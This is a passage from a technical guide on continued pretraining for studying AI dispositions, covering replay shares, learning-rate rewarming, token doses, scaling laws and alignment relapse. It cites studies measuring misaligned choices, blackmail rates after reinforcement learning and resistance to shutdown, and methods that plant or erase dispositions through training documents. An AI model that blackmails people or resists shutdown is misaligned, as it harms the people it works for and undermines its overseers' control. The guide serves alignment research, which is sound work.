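| 5% | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.21 | 2.51 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 25% | – | – | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.16 | 2.54 | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| Retrained on both | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.26 | 1.25 |

Mixing in 1 per cent old text prevented about two thirds of the forgetting in the English run (SlimPajama) and over half in the German run, with almost no increase in loss on the new text. With 5 per cent replay for SlimPajama and 25 per cent for German, the average loss on old and new text came within 0.02 of the retrained model's. A 10-billion-parameter model with 5 per cent replay on SlimPajama also came within 0.02. Each condition had one run.

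Two models can have similar average losses but perform differently on each dataset. With 25 per cent replay, the German model had a higher loss than the retrained one on the Pile (2.33 against 2.26) and a lower loss on German (1.16 against 1.25). The text seen later in training had the stronger effect, as it did in Tice and colleagues' experiments with documents about AI. This difference may not matter to a developer who wants a model that knows both languages, but it should matter to a researcher who wants to imitate a from-scratch run.

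### Rewarming on unchanged data

Ibrahim and colleagues then repeated the rewarming on the Pile itself, changing the schedule but not the data. The loss on the Pile still rose by as much as 0.1, compared with 0.35 when the model switched to SlimPajama. When they rewarmed to twice the original peak learning rate, the rises were 0.2 and 0.45. A rise of 0.1 means the model gives the correct next token about 10 per cent less probability, on a geometric average.

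After subtracting the control, the change of corpus accounts for a rise of 0.25 at both learning rates. A researcher who compared the SlimPajama run only with the released model would attribute the whole rise to the new text, overstating its effect by 40 per cent at the lower rate and 80 per cent at the higher one.

Tissue and colleagues' formula gives similar figures for the control. Their fitted value of C is 0.411, and a lasting change in the learning rate eventually changes S₂ by about 1,000 times that amount. Raising the rate from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁴ should therefore increase the loss by 0.411 × 1,000 × 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, or 0.11, and raising it to 6 × 10⁻⁴ should increase the loss by 0.23. The constants come from a different model and different data, so the close agreement may be partly luck. The estimate also leaves out the small gain from further training.

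Gupta and colleagues ran the same control for 50 billion tokens, and Ibrahim and colleagues plotted the first 100 billion tokens of theirs. Both report that the models recovered slowly from the disturbance, even on the kind of data they had already learned. A long cosine schedule keeps the learning rate high throughout that period, but a short run that decays fully should recover more of the loss. Neither group measured dispositions, so it's unclear how much rewarming alone would change a model's choices.

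### A model that did better without rewarming

Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse, Don't Retrain*, reached the opposite conclusion about warmup. They started with a 15-billion-parameter NVIDIA model that had been trained on 8 trillion tokens while its learning rate fell from 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. They continued training for 300 billion tokens without a warmup, starting at that final rate and lowering it to a hundredth of that. The model averaged 55.7 per cent on four benchmarks, compared with 54.8 to 55.1 per cent for three schedules with a warmup.

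These results conflict less than they seem to. Both groups started from models whose learning rate had decayed to a tenth of its peak, but the highest fixed peak that Parmar and colleagues tried was only 1.5 times the final rate, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues raised the rate tenfold. Two of the three warmups also started below the final rate, so they partly tested the effect of starting with too low a rate. Nobody tried rewarming the 15-billion-parameter model to its full peak rate.

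The amount of new material also differed. Almost all of Parmar and colleagues' text came from sources the model had already trained on. The only new source was 2.8 billion tokens of questions and answers, so the model had less to gain from a high learning rate. Their continuation was also short, at about 4 per cent of the original pretraining tokens, while Ibrahim and colleagues added 67 or 100 per cent. A long continuation gives a model time to recover from the disturbance.

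The evidence against warmup is also thin. Most of the gap came from one benchmark, school mathematics in Spanish, Japanese and Thai, where the model without warmup scored 45.2 and the others scored 41.5 to 42.5. Scores were close on the other three tests, and two of the warmups did slightly better on Python coding. Parmar and colleagues report no repeated runs. Their advice is reasonable for a short continuation on familiar text, but it can't apply to a model whose learning rate ended at zero, because that model can't learn until the rate is raised.

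### How much old text to replay

The share of old data varies widely. *Simple and Scalable Strategies* cites two projects that used 30 and 60 per cent, and *Replay on Demand* (2026) uses fixed shares from about 10 to 65 per cent as baselines. Most of the benefit seems to come from the first part of the share. For *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026), Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues trained models on English, French and German in turn. In the 2025 version of the paper, the 6-billion-parameter model's final loss, averaged over the three languages, was 1.47 without replay, 1.08 with 25 per cent replay and 0.97 with 50 per cent. They conclude that a small share of replay is a better use of compute than a larger model, but that a high share is not.

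Replay can also help a model learn the new text. In Kotha and Liang's 150-million-parameter models, mixing the best share of generic text into fine-tuning helped as much as using up to 1.87 times as much target data. They also continued training Llama 3.1 8B on 200 million tokens of Basque, replaying text from the public SlimPajama collection in place of Llama's unreleased training data. Replay raised accuracy on a Basque reasoning test by 2 per cent. It helped most when the model had seen little of the target text before, and it no longer helped when three quarters of that text was already in pretraining.

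Whether replaying old data helps depends on the learning rate. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 runs with a 630-million-parameter dense model and a 3-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. The dense model trained on 200 billion tokens of web text and then on 21 billion more tokens, of which 10 to 48 per cent were mathematics. The number of mathematics tokens stayed the same within each comparison, so adding replay meant introducing the mathematics earlier and spreading it out. This gave a lower final loss on mathematics when the learning rate fell throughout the second phase, but putting all the mathematics at the end with no replay worked best when the rate stayed constant.

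Documents at the end of a long decay arrive when the learning rate is too low for the model to learn much from them. Mixing in replay moves some of them earlier, when the rate is higher. Similarly, the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) reports that raising the share of curated text in the last tenth of training improved a model with a warmup-stable-decay schedule but slightly hurt one with a cosine schedule, whose rate was already low by then.

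A high learning rate after the model has trained on the documents is also a problem, because later updates overwrite what it learned from them. *Octen-WebGR* (2026), a study of models that memorise identifiers for web pages, found that the sum of the learning rates over the later steps predicted forgetting well, but the number of steps did not. The model retained items best when they came late in training, while the rate was still high enough for it to learn them.

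For each way of adding the mathematics data, *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* tested several points at which to start lowering the learning rate. In all 19 comparisons, it worked best to lower the rate only during the last 10 to 40 per cent of the period in which the model saw the new text. These experiments measured loss on mathematics or code, and the best timing for training a disposition could differ.

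### Starting before the decay or skipping it

*Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (Wang, Tissue and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to start from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate decays. The less a model's learning rate had fallen during pretraining, the better the model learned new text afterwards, with or without rewarming. Gupta and colleagues had found no benefit from starting at earlier checkpoints, but their checkpoints also differed in how much training they had received.

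Developers could also skip the decay. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), two base models trained without decay scored 1.7 and 0.8 points lower on benchmarks than the best models with decay. After supervised fine-tuning, the models trained without decay scored 0.3 and 1.1 points higher. The gains are small, but they suggest that a researcher who post-trains every branch should not choose a schedule from the base models' scores alone.

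A branch kept at a constant learning rate is hard to evaluate because its scores fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next. *Nemotron 3 Super* (NVIDIA, 2026) averaged the weights of recent checkpoints to judge the model's quality without a separate decay run for each test. If a researcher averages checkpoints from a treated branch, the control branch needs the same averaging over the same steps.

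### What the two branches must share

Wang and colleagues offer a formal reason for the control branch. They trained models of 106 million to 1.7 billion parameters and found that the loss during continued pretraining splits into two parts:

loss = loss on the same schedule with unchanged data + B × (1 − (1 + E × S)^(−β))

The first part follows Tissue and colleagues' formula and includes the effect of any rewarming. The second part is the effect of the change in data. In that term, B, E and β are fitted constants, and S is the sum of the learning rates since the switch. A control branch on the same schedule measures the first part, so subtracting the control's loss leaves the second.

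The second part still depends on the schedule through S, because the same documents have a larger effect when the learning rate is higher or lasts longer. Two studies with different schedules can find different effects from identical documents, so each should report its schedule in full. The split is also approximate, because lowering the rate reduces the loss by different amounts on different kinds of text.

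Both branches should also read the same replay documents at the same steps. If only the treated branch receives old text, the difference between the branches will also reflect what the replay preserved and any help it gave the model in learning the new documents. The rest of the control's text should resemble the treated documents in everything except the content under study. If those documents are synthetic, the control should use machine-written text of similar length and style on an unrelated subject. Ordinary web text would be closer to what the model already knows, so the control would see a smaller change in data and forget less.

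When the intervention removes a subject, the researcher has to filter the treated branch's replay as well, or it will put the subject back.

### A schedule for 2 billion tokens

Suppose a researcher wants to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens of synthetic documents and 1 billion tokens of replay. The model's learning rate originally peaked at 3 × 10⁻⁴ and ended at zero. The developers did not release the optimizer state.

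Each batch contains 256 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 1.05 million tokens, so the run takes 1,907 steps. Half of the sequences in every batch are replay.

| Steps | Tokens read by the end | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 60 | 63 million | Rises from 0 to 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 61 to 1,335 | 1.4 billion | Stays at 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,336 to 1,907 | 2.0 billion | Falls in a straight line to 0 |

**Peak rate.** Wang and colleagues give a tenth of the original peak as an example of common practice. By the formula above, rewarming from zero to this rate should raise the loss by about 0.01, compared with 0.12 for rewarming to the full peak. If pretraining had instead ended at a tenth of the peak rate, the new peak would equal that final rate, and the schedule would be close to Parmar and colleagues' recipe.

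A 60-step warmup gives the optimizer's running averages, which start at zero, time to build up before the learning rate peaks. The usual warmup of 1 per cent of training would last only 19 steps.

The decay covers the last 30 per cent of the run, and the synthetic documents continue to the end. This is within the 10 to 40 per cent range, but the experiments behind that range started from models still at their peak rate. On their cosine-trained model, Parmar and colleagues found that a warmup-stable-decay schedule scored 2.9 points lower than a cosine one, so a control run with a cosine schedule is worthwhile. With the same peak, a cosine schedule has a summed learning rate about 40 per cent lower, so its peak should be 5 × 10⁻⁵ for a like-for-like comparison.

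Making half of the training data old data is a cautious choice for a narrow set of new documents, and Tice and colleagues used the same share. In the German experiment, a half share preserved the old knowledge best but made the new text slightly harder to learn. Ibrahim and colleagues found that differences between shares appear early in training, so short runs with 10, 25 and 50 per cent old data would show whether a lower share is enough.

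This is a long extrapolation, because Ibrahim and colleagues' advice is for runs with at least 100 billion new tokens. The researcher should also try peak learning rates of 1 × 10⁻⁵ and 1 × 10⁻⁴. At the speed Tice and colleagues reported, each full run would take about 75 H100-hours. The researcher should choose among the rates using the control documents and general tests, before looking at the disposition under study. Otherwise, they may choose the schedule that gives the most striking result.

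Signs that the rate is too high:

- The control branch's loss on old text rises by much more than 0.01 and is still well above its starting value after the decay.
- General benchmark scores fall in the control as well as in the treated branch.
- The control's disposition moves away from the released model's by about as much as the treated branch's does.
- The loss spikes repeatedly after the warmup has ended.

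Signs that it is too low:

- The loss on held-out synthetic documents barely falls.
- The treated model can't answer simple questions about what the documents describe.
- Tripling the rate greatly improves learning of the documents without raising the loss on old text.

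## Deciding how many tokens to train on

The example schedule above ran for 2 billion tokens, half of them synthetic documents. Studies of dispositions have used anywhere from a million tokens to several billion, and a paper that gives a single figure could mean any of three things: the total number of tokens in the continuation (T), the tokens of intervention text (I), or the intervention's share of the mix (s). They are linked by

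I = s × T

so a researcher can't change one of them alone. Doubling the documents in a run of fixed length doubles their share. Doubling them at a fixed share doubles the length of the run, and with it the sum of the learning rates. A paper that reports two of the numbers lets readers work out the third.

### Token budgets in studies of dispositions

In the table, the last column gives the comparison model's result first and the treated model's second.

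| Study | Model size | Total tokens | Intervention tokens | Share | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues, continued pretraining | 6.9 billion | 1 billion | 500 million | 50% | Misaligned choices after post-training: 35%, 15% |
| Tice and colleagues, midtraining | 6.9 billion | 50 billion | 500 million | 1% | Misaligned choices after post-training: 35%, 24% |
| Nutter and colleagues | 14 billion | 27 million | 14 million | 50% | Behaviour score after instruction tuning: 29, 46 |
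| Cho and colleagues | 120 billion | About 1 billion | About 500 million | 50% | Blackmail after reinforcement learning: 45%, 32.5% |
| OpenAI | About o4-mini's size | 340 million | 340 million | 100% | No significant difference on agentic tests |
| Baines and colleagues | 4 billion | 100 million | 50 million | 50% | Charter choices after fine-tuning: 9%, 12% |
| Baines and colleagues | 12 billion | 100 million | 50 million | 50% | Charter choices after fine-tuning: 22%, 65% |
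| Baines and colleagues | 27 billion | 380 million | 190 million | 50% | Charter choices after fine-tuning: 43%, 75% |
| Baines and colleagues | About 110 billion | 380 million | 190 million | 50% | Charter choices after fine-tuning: 37%, 90% |

The effects are not comparable across studies, because each measured a different behaviour after different later training. The token budgets aren't fully comparable either, because it is unclear whether Baines and colleagues count replay in theirs. They mix their synthetic documents with an equal amount of replay and mostly call their doses tokens of midtraining, which could include both. But they once refer to a "motivational-token dose" of 190 million, which suggests that the figure counts only the documents, so the table treats it that way. If the doses include replay, both token columns should be halved for their models.

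### Doses from 1 million to 1 billion tokens

Baines and colleagues tested the widest range of doses, using their fictional charter for dispatchers who assign trading runs to ships' crews. Under the Charter, the dispatcher ignores price. A crew qualifies if it has enough skill for the run, any specialty the run requires, and fewer than three runs that week. The dispatcher gives the run to the qualifying crew with the fewest runs that year, and further rules break ties. Under the rival motivation, called Coin, the dispatcher picks whichever crew leaves the most profit.

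They trained some models on Charter documents, some on Coin documents and some on unrelated text. They then trained every model on about 100 million tokens of instruction-tuning data and on the fine-tuning examples that fit both motivations, and tested it on 3,000 decisions where the two motivations lead to different crews.

The table gives the percentage of decisions in which the model picked the Charter's crew. The last column shows results after 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2 per cent, were replaced with ones that favoured Coin. A dash means no comparable model was made.

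| Model | Dose, millions of tokens | Unrelated text | Coin documents | Charter documents | Charter documents, then 2% Coin examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1 | 12 | 11 | 11 | – |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5 | 10 | 10 | 11 | – |
| Gemma 3 4B | 50 | 9 | 9 | 12 | – |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1 | 21 | 24 | 18 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5 | 29 | 24 | 39 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 19 | 18 | 20 | 49 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50 | 22 | 12 | 65 | 9 |
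| Gemma 3 27B | 5 | 40 | 34 | 48 | 5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 19 | 32 | 30 | 46 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50 | 26 | 23 | 62 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 190 | 43 | 12 | 75 | 5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 20 | 53 | 18 | 84 | 15 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 190 | 37 | 5 | 90 | 13 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 1,000 | – | – | 89 | 17 |

In Gemma 3 12B, training on a million tokens of Charter documents had no clear effect, but the effect grew steadily with larger doses. In Gemma 3 27B, going from 50 to 190 million tokens raised the Charter rate from 62 to 75 per cent, but the control's rate rose from 26 to 43 per cent, so the difference shrank from 36 points to 32. A researcher without control branches would have concluded that the larger dose was still helping.

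None of the controls was trained on text about the Charter, yet the rates for the 27B controls ranged from 26 to 43 per cent. The extra unrelated text could explain some of this, but the rates don't rise or fall steadily with dose, so chance variation between runs is a more likely cause. Baines and colleagues trained most conditions only once, so small differences between neighbouring doses mean little, even with 3,000 decisions per model.

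GLM-4.5-Air gained nothing between 190 million and 1 billion tokens. Its Charter rate was already about 90 per cent, so this test could not have shown much further gain. The 20-million-token GLM models came from an earlier version of the training recipe, so that row is only a rough guide.

In the main test, Gemma 3 4B picked the cheaper crew about four times in five, however many tokens of Charter documents it had trained on. But training on 50 million tokens, the largest dose, had prepared the model to learn the Charter from a few clear examples. When 2 per cent of the fine-tuning examples favoured the Charter, this model made the Charter choice 26 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for its control. At 1 and 5 million tokens, the difference was at most two percentage points.

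### Conflicting examples in later training

In the last column of the table, no model chose the Charter's crew more than 17 per cent of the time, whatever the dose. The conflicting examples were 300 to 1,200 tokens long, so 164 of them contain between 50,000 and 200,000 tokens, at most about a thousandth of the 190-million-token dose.

Controls that received the same conflicting examples chose the Charter's crew 4 to 10 per cent of the time, and the Gemma models trained on Charter documents did no better overall. GLM-4.5-Air kept some of its advantage. At 190 million tokens, the shift in log-odds from the Charter documents, relative to the control, fell from 2.7 to 1.0 after the researchers added conflicting examples.

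Using five times as many documents, 1 billion tokens instead of 190 million, raised the rate only from 13 to 17 per cent, a shift of 0.3 in log-odds. If each further fivefold increase produced the same shift, GLM would need more than 3 trillion tokens of Charter documents to get back to 50 per cent. One run at each size is too little for a real forecast, but the results suggest that training on more documents is an impractical defence against contradictory fine-tuning.

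The Coin motivation was more resistant to conflicting examples. After 190 million tokens of Coin documents and 2 per cent Charter examples, GLM's Coin choices fell from 92 to 46 per cent. Baines and colleagues describe the preference as reversing in both directions, but in their full results this model still chose Coin more often than the Charter, which it chose 38 per cent of the time. Its control chose the Charter 77 per cent of the time. No other model in their study was this resistant, and they did not train any model on a billion tokens of Coin documents.

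The conflicting examples also made the models sensitive to price. On average, the Charter's crew cost about one and a half times as much as the cheapest crew. When the fine-tuning examples left the motivation open, GLM chose the Charter's crew about equally often regardless of the price difference. After fine-tuning on the conflicting examples, it chose that crew much less often as the price difference grew.

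In conversation, the two versions of GLM showed about equal knowledge of the Charter's rules, recited them equally often and expressed a similar preference for rules over profit. Judged by knowledge or stated values, 190 million tokens was enough with or without the conflicting examples, but judged by the model's actual assignments, it was enough only without them. Whether a given number of tokens is enough therefore depends on both the test used and the training that follows.

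### Rules that the fine-tuning did not demonstrate

A developer may want documents to teach a model more than the later examples show. Baines and colleagues tested this in GLM and Gemma 3 27B by demonstrating only five of the seven rules. The controls learned those five without any Charter documents. The other two rules were the weekly limit on runs and a tie-break based on how often a crew had recently been deferred. The 190-million-token dose raised compliance with these two in both models, but only to 53 per cent in GLM, even though the same dose gave GLM a 90 per cent Charter rate on the main test.

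Part of this gain came from worked examples in the documents. About half of the Charter documents work through a specific assignment, and the rest discuss the rules in general terms. When the researchers replaced the worked examples of the two rules with descriptions, the gain shrank in both models.

They also removed worked examples of every rule from the corpus for Gemma 3 12B. After training on 50 million tokens of descriptions alone, the model made the Charter choice in 37 per cent of the main test's decisions, 15 points above its control. The usual corpus had produced a 10-point effect with 5 million tokens and a 43-point effect with 50 million. By this measure, leaving out the worked examples reduced the effect about as much as cutting the usual corpus from 50 million tokens to between a tenth and a third of that.

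Results were weaker still in a second invented setting, a programming language called Python 4 in which every line ends with two semicolons. The researchers trained Gemma 4 12B, Gemma 4 31B and GLM-4.5-Air on documents about eight of its rules, using more tokens for larger models, up to 200 million. They then fine-tuned the models on examples that used only four of the rules. At every model size, this improved the models' use of those four and reduced their use of the others. Training on more document tokens might have increased the models' use of the rules before fine-tuning, but it would not necessarily have prevented the decline afterwards.

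### What pretraining is worth in new text

Research on scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's error to its size and training data, gives a more general account of why returns to new text diminish. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained some models on Python code from random weights and others on English text first. They then asked how much extra Python a from-scratch model would need to match a pretrained one of the same size. They call this amount the *effective data transferred*, D_T. For small Python datasets, they found that

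D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_F is the number of characters of Python in the fine-tuning set, and N is the number of non-embedding parameters. For transfer from English to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

For a 40-million-parameter model with 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives about 140 million characters, or 470 times the fine-tuning set. Hernandez and colleagues' measured curves show about 1,000 times for this case, so the formula is off by a factor of about two.

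The exponent α determines how much a larger dose adds. While the fine-tuning set is small, nearly all of the model's effective data comes from pretraining, so using ten times as much Python multiplies the total by only 10^0.18, or about 1.5, compared with 10 for a model trained from scratch. When half of the pretraining text was code in other programming languages, α fell to 0.096, and a tenfold increase in Python multiplied the effective data by 1.25. If documents about AI behave similarly, a larger dose would add less to a base model already trained on many related documents.

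Pretraining can also do harm. Among the smallest models, with about a million parameters, those trained from scratch on more than 100 million characters of Python outperformed the pretrained ones. Small pretrained models failed to catch up even with 10 or 100 times the data that a from-scratch model needs to come within 1 per cent of its best performance. Hernandez and colleagues call this *ossification*, because pretraining seems to keep the weights from adapting fully. They had tuned their training settings for English text and from-scratch runs, and suggest that better settings might remove the problem. It may not affect large models at all.

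### Why further tokens help less in a heavily trained base

Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, measured how the length of the original pretraining changes the benefit of further training. They pretrained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on general web text, then continued on code or mathematics. In other experiments, they enlarged the model before continuing. Across more than 450 runs, this formula fitted best:

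L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

- L is the loss on held-out text of the new kind.
- D₁ is the number of tokens in the original pretraining, and D₂ the number in the continuation.
- A sets the scale of the loss that training can reduce, and E is the loss that remains however long the model trains.
- α₁ measures how much a longer pretraining lowers the loss.
- α₂ measures how fast new tokens lower it further.
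- α₃ measures how much longer pretraining slows that improvement.

Leaving out the last of these, the interaction, made the error in fitting the code results a third larger. The same form also fitted runs with 25 per cent replay and runs that started from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate decayed.

For continued pretraining on code, their fit across model sizes gives A = 15.062, α₁ = 0.048, α₂ = 0.126, α₃ = 0.001 and E = 0.105. It also adds a term for model size, which comes to 0.196 for a billion parameters. Take a billion-parameter base that has trained on 7 billion tokens. With natural logarithms, the exponent on D₂ is −0.126 + 0.001 × 22.7, or −0.103. After a billion tokens of code, the loss is

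15.062 × (7 × 10⁹)^(−0.048) × (10⁹)^(−0.103) + 0.196 + 0.105 ≈ 0.90

The next table repeats the calculation for a larger dose and a longer pretraining.

| Original pretraining | Loss after 1 billion tokens of code | Loss after 10 billion | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion tokens | 0.898 | 0.771 | 0.126 |
| 70 billion tokens | 0.861 | 0.745 | 0.116 |

The longer-trained base has the lower loss at both doses but gains about 8 per cent less from the additional code, mostly because it has less left to learn. The interaction contributes little here, although its size is uncertain because the published α₃ has only one significant digit.

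In this formula, longer pretraining starts to hurt only when the natural logarithm of D₂ exceeds α₁/α₃. With the constants for code, that happens at about 7 × 10²⁰ tokens, far more text than exists. The formula is therefore not a reason to avoid a heavily trained base. Such a base may still be easier to damage, as Springer and colleagues found. Liew and Kato looked for the predicted crossover in models they had enlarged, where it should come sooner, but the differences were too small to distinguish from noise.

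Their rule for when to train from scratch applies to enlarging a model by *stacking*, which means doubling its depth with a copy of its own layers. Let N be its size before stacking. Suppose the original model trains on D* tokens and the stacked model on another D*. Training from scratch wins once D* exceeds roughly

13 × (N/10¹¹)^(−0.6 − 0.04 log(N/10¹¹)) trillion tokens

This gives 13 trillion tokens for a 100-billion-parameter model and about 42 trillion for a 10-billion-parameter one. Both are long extrapolations from models with at most a billion parameters.

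Liew and Kato give no such threshold for continuing at the same model size, as most data experiments do, but their constants for models trained only on code allow a comparison. A billion-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens of code would reach a loss of about 0.92 from scratch, compared with 0.77 if it had already been pretrained on 7 billion tokens. The two fitted curves don't cross at any practical number of code tokens. Very small models trained on a great deal of data could be an exception because of ossification.

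All of these laws predict loss on text, and dispositions may not follow a similar law. When 2 per cent of the fine-tuning examples changed, GLM's Charter choices fell by 77 points while its knowledge of the Charter stayed about the same. Nobody could have predicted that drop from a smooth curve of loss on Charter documents. Liew and Kato also studied continuations of billions of tokens, while many disposition studies use tens or hundreds of millions.

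### A procedure for finding the dose

Without a scaling law, the researcher has to measure the effect at several token counts. The steps below use the earlier schedule, with 1 billion tokens of replay and 1 billion of synthetic text.

1. **Vary only the content of the synthetic text.** Train four branches with 16 million, 63 million, 250 million and 1 billion tokens of intervention documents. Fill the rest of the synthetic half with machine-written documents on unrelated subjects. The total length, replay and schedule stay the same, so one branch with no intervention documents can serve as the control for all four. At the earlier estimate of 75 H100-hours per run, the five branches take about 375 hours.

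2. **Measure the variation between runs.** Train the control and one middle dose twice more with different seeds, which adds about 300 hours. The 17-point spread among the controls for Gemma 3 27B shows how misleading a single run can be.

3. **Save and test checkpoints along the way.** These show whether the effect is still growing or settled early. Compare each one with the control's checkpoint at the same step. Checkpoints from the constant part of the schedule may understate what a finished model can do, so judge the size of the effect from the completed runs.

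4. **Find where the effect levels off.** Plot the difference from the control in log-odds against the logarithm of the dose. The effect has levelled off when a fourfold increase changes it by less than the variation between runs. If the rate is already near 0 or 100 per cent, use harder questions before drawing that conclusion. If no dose has any effect, first check whether the model can perform the behaviour at all, then whether it learns the behaviour faster than the control from a few clear examples, as Gemma 3 4B did.

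5. **Test whether the effect survives.** Post-train the control, the smallest dose at which the effect levelled off and the next larger dose. If the smallest such dose is the largest one tested, train a larger one for comparison. Fine-tune copies of each on examples of which none, 0.5, 2 or 8 per cent contradict the documents. Test them on situations that the fine-tuning examples covered and on some that only the documents did.

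If the larger dose holds up clearly better in step 5, the levelling-off before post-training was misleading, and even larger doses are worth trying. If both doses fail at about the same point, more documents of the same kind probably won't help. The researcher could then add worked examples to the documents, or demonstrate the missing behaviour in post-training, where a few hundred examples can have more effect than a very large number of midtraining tokens.

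## Measuring interference from dispositions the model already has

A dose of documents that works in one base model may fail in another, because released models already tend towards or against the behaviour before the researcher adds any text. A released model may have been trained on trillions of tokens that led it to predict the same behaviour or the opposite, whereas a model trained from scratch starts with no settled tendencies and forms them from the documents under study and the rest of the corpus together.

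An existing disposition can distort the measured effect in three ways. *Resistance* means a new tendency takes more text to establish than it would without the old one. *Relapse* means the new tendency appears but fades when the model trains further on neutral text. A *ceiling* means the model already behaves as the documents recommend, so training on them can produce almost no measurable change.

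Suppose a control branch resists shutdown on 1 per cent of 1,000 questions. Training on documents that lower the log-odds of resistance by 1.0 would reduce the count from 10 answers to about 4, a difference that could easily be chance. From a starting rate of 50 per cent, the same shift would reduce it from 500 answers to 269. Real base models can start with too little room to measure a change. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) left the Qwen3-8B base model out of its safety tests because it already included safety alignment. A researcher can spot a ceiling by testing the model before training it, but resistance and relapse take more work to detect.

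### The compression argument

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that language models are "elastic": they resist fine-tuning and tend to return to what they learned in pretraining. The theoretical part of the argument goes like this:

1. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because likely tokens need shorter codes. Lower training loss means better compression.
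2. A model of limited size can't capture every pattern in its data. Ji and colleagues picture each dataset as a tree of possible continuations and assume that the model learns only the top layers.
3. When a model trains on several datasets, it learns an average of their probabilities, weighted by size. Pretraining text dominates this average.
4. Adding a small new dataset changes the average, and so changes how well the model compresses the older datasets.

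Let k be the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data (the examples that teach the intended behaviour). Ji and colleagues derive that, up to a constant factor,

change in compression of alignment data ≈ k × change in compression of pretraining data

With a trillion tokens of pretraining data and a billion of alignment data, the ratio k is 1,000. If the datasets are pictured as two springs joined end to end, the smaller dataset is the softer spring, so the same pull stretches it further.

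The derivation assumes that the probabilities in every dataset follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few continuations are far more common than the rest. Ji and colleagues call this their main theoretical limitation. The direction of the change is also uncertain, because they define a rise in the normalised compression rate as better compression but interpret it as a loss.

A bigger problem for continued pretraining is that the theorem describes a model trained on all the datasets together, so it doesn't account for the order of the data. In Tice and colleagues' base models, order or concentration clearly mattered, since late documents had more influence than eleven times as many documents spread throughout training.

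### Experiments on resistance and rebound

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on each of three datasets, saving a copy after each third of the data. They collected each copy's answers to new prompts, then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers, and later copies on earlier copies' answers. The loss was lower when later copies were trained on earlier copies' answers in all 27 comparisons, by between 0.0002 and 0.096.

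The result is consistent with resistance, but there are other explanations. The two directions use different answers, and an earlier copy's answers may be easier to predict. The later copy has also passed through the earlier state during training. Since even the earliest copy had trained on a third of the data, the test doesn't measure a return to the base model.

For the rebound test, they trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models trained on more of the positive or safe examples scored higher at first, but during the second round of training their scores fell faster before levelling off, and ended up lower.

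The early drop was steeper as Qwen models increased from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and as TinyLlama's pretraining increased from 2 to 3 trillion tokens. Ji and colleagues also found rebound when they reversed the order and trained on negative reviews first. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) gives the same explanation in terms of distance, saying that deeper alignment moves a model further from its stable pretrained state, so the force pulling it back is stronger.

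But the opposite examples would change the model's behaviour even if it had no tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour. A model that gives those examples a low probability receives larger gradients from them, so the best-aligned models should lose their alignment fastest at first. Distinguishing a tendency to return from ordinary learning requires further training on text that favours neither behaviour.

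### Relapse in base models

Huang and colleagues ran such a test on the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, after a short round of general instruction tuning. They taught the models to give safe answers using four datasets, ranging from a fixed template to answers in many styles. They then trained the models on either unsafe answers or Alpaca, a general instruction dataset unrelated to safety. Starting from the same safety rate, models taught with narrower data lost their safety faster in both cases. If a researcher's synthetic documents all sound alike, a relapse might therefore be due more to the documents than to the model's earlier disposition.

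Their theory also explains rebound without a stored memory of pretraining. Let p be the probability of an aligned answer. For a single-token answer, one training step changes p in proportion to

p(1 − p) × (driving force + rebound force)

The driving force measures how much the new training text favours aligned answers over others. In the simplest version of the theory, the rebound force depends only on the model's current predictions:

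rebound force = −p × C₁ + (1 − p) × C₂

C₁ measures how concentrated the model's aligned answers are, and C₂ measures the same for its other answers. Each is a sum of squared probabilities, which equals 1 if a single answer has all the probability and is close to 0 if many answers share it. The first term usually dominates when p is high and pushes p down, while the second pushes p up when it is low. Narrow training data raise the concentration and so strengthen the rebound.

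The formula is also a reason to compare effects in log-odds. Converting a small change in p to log-odds means dividing it by p(1 − p), which cancels the same factor in the formula. The cancellation is only approximate for an average over many questions or for longer answers.

A model can return to its baseline behaviour without losing everything it learned. Huang and colleagues trained models towards a behaviour, reversed the training until their scores were back near the baseline, and then repeated the original training. Models that had received more of the original training relearned the behaviour faster, even though all restarted from similar scores. A simple pull towards pretraining doesn't explain this difference. The pattern held across three random seeds and in tests of safety, sentiment and broad misalignment. However, these were all short supervised runs on example answers, and Huang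 and colleagues don't claim to have measured the two forces directly.

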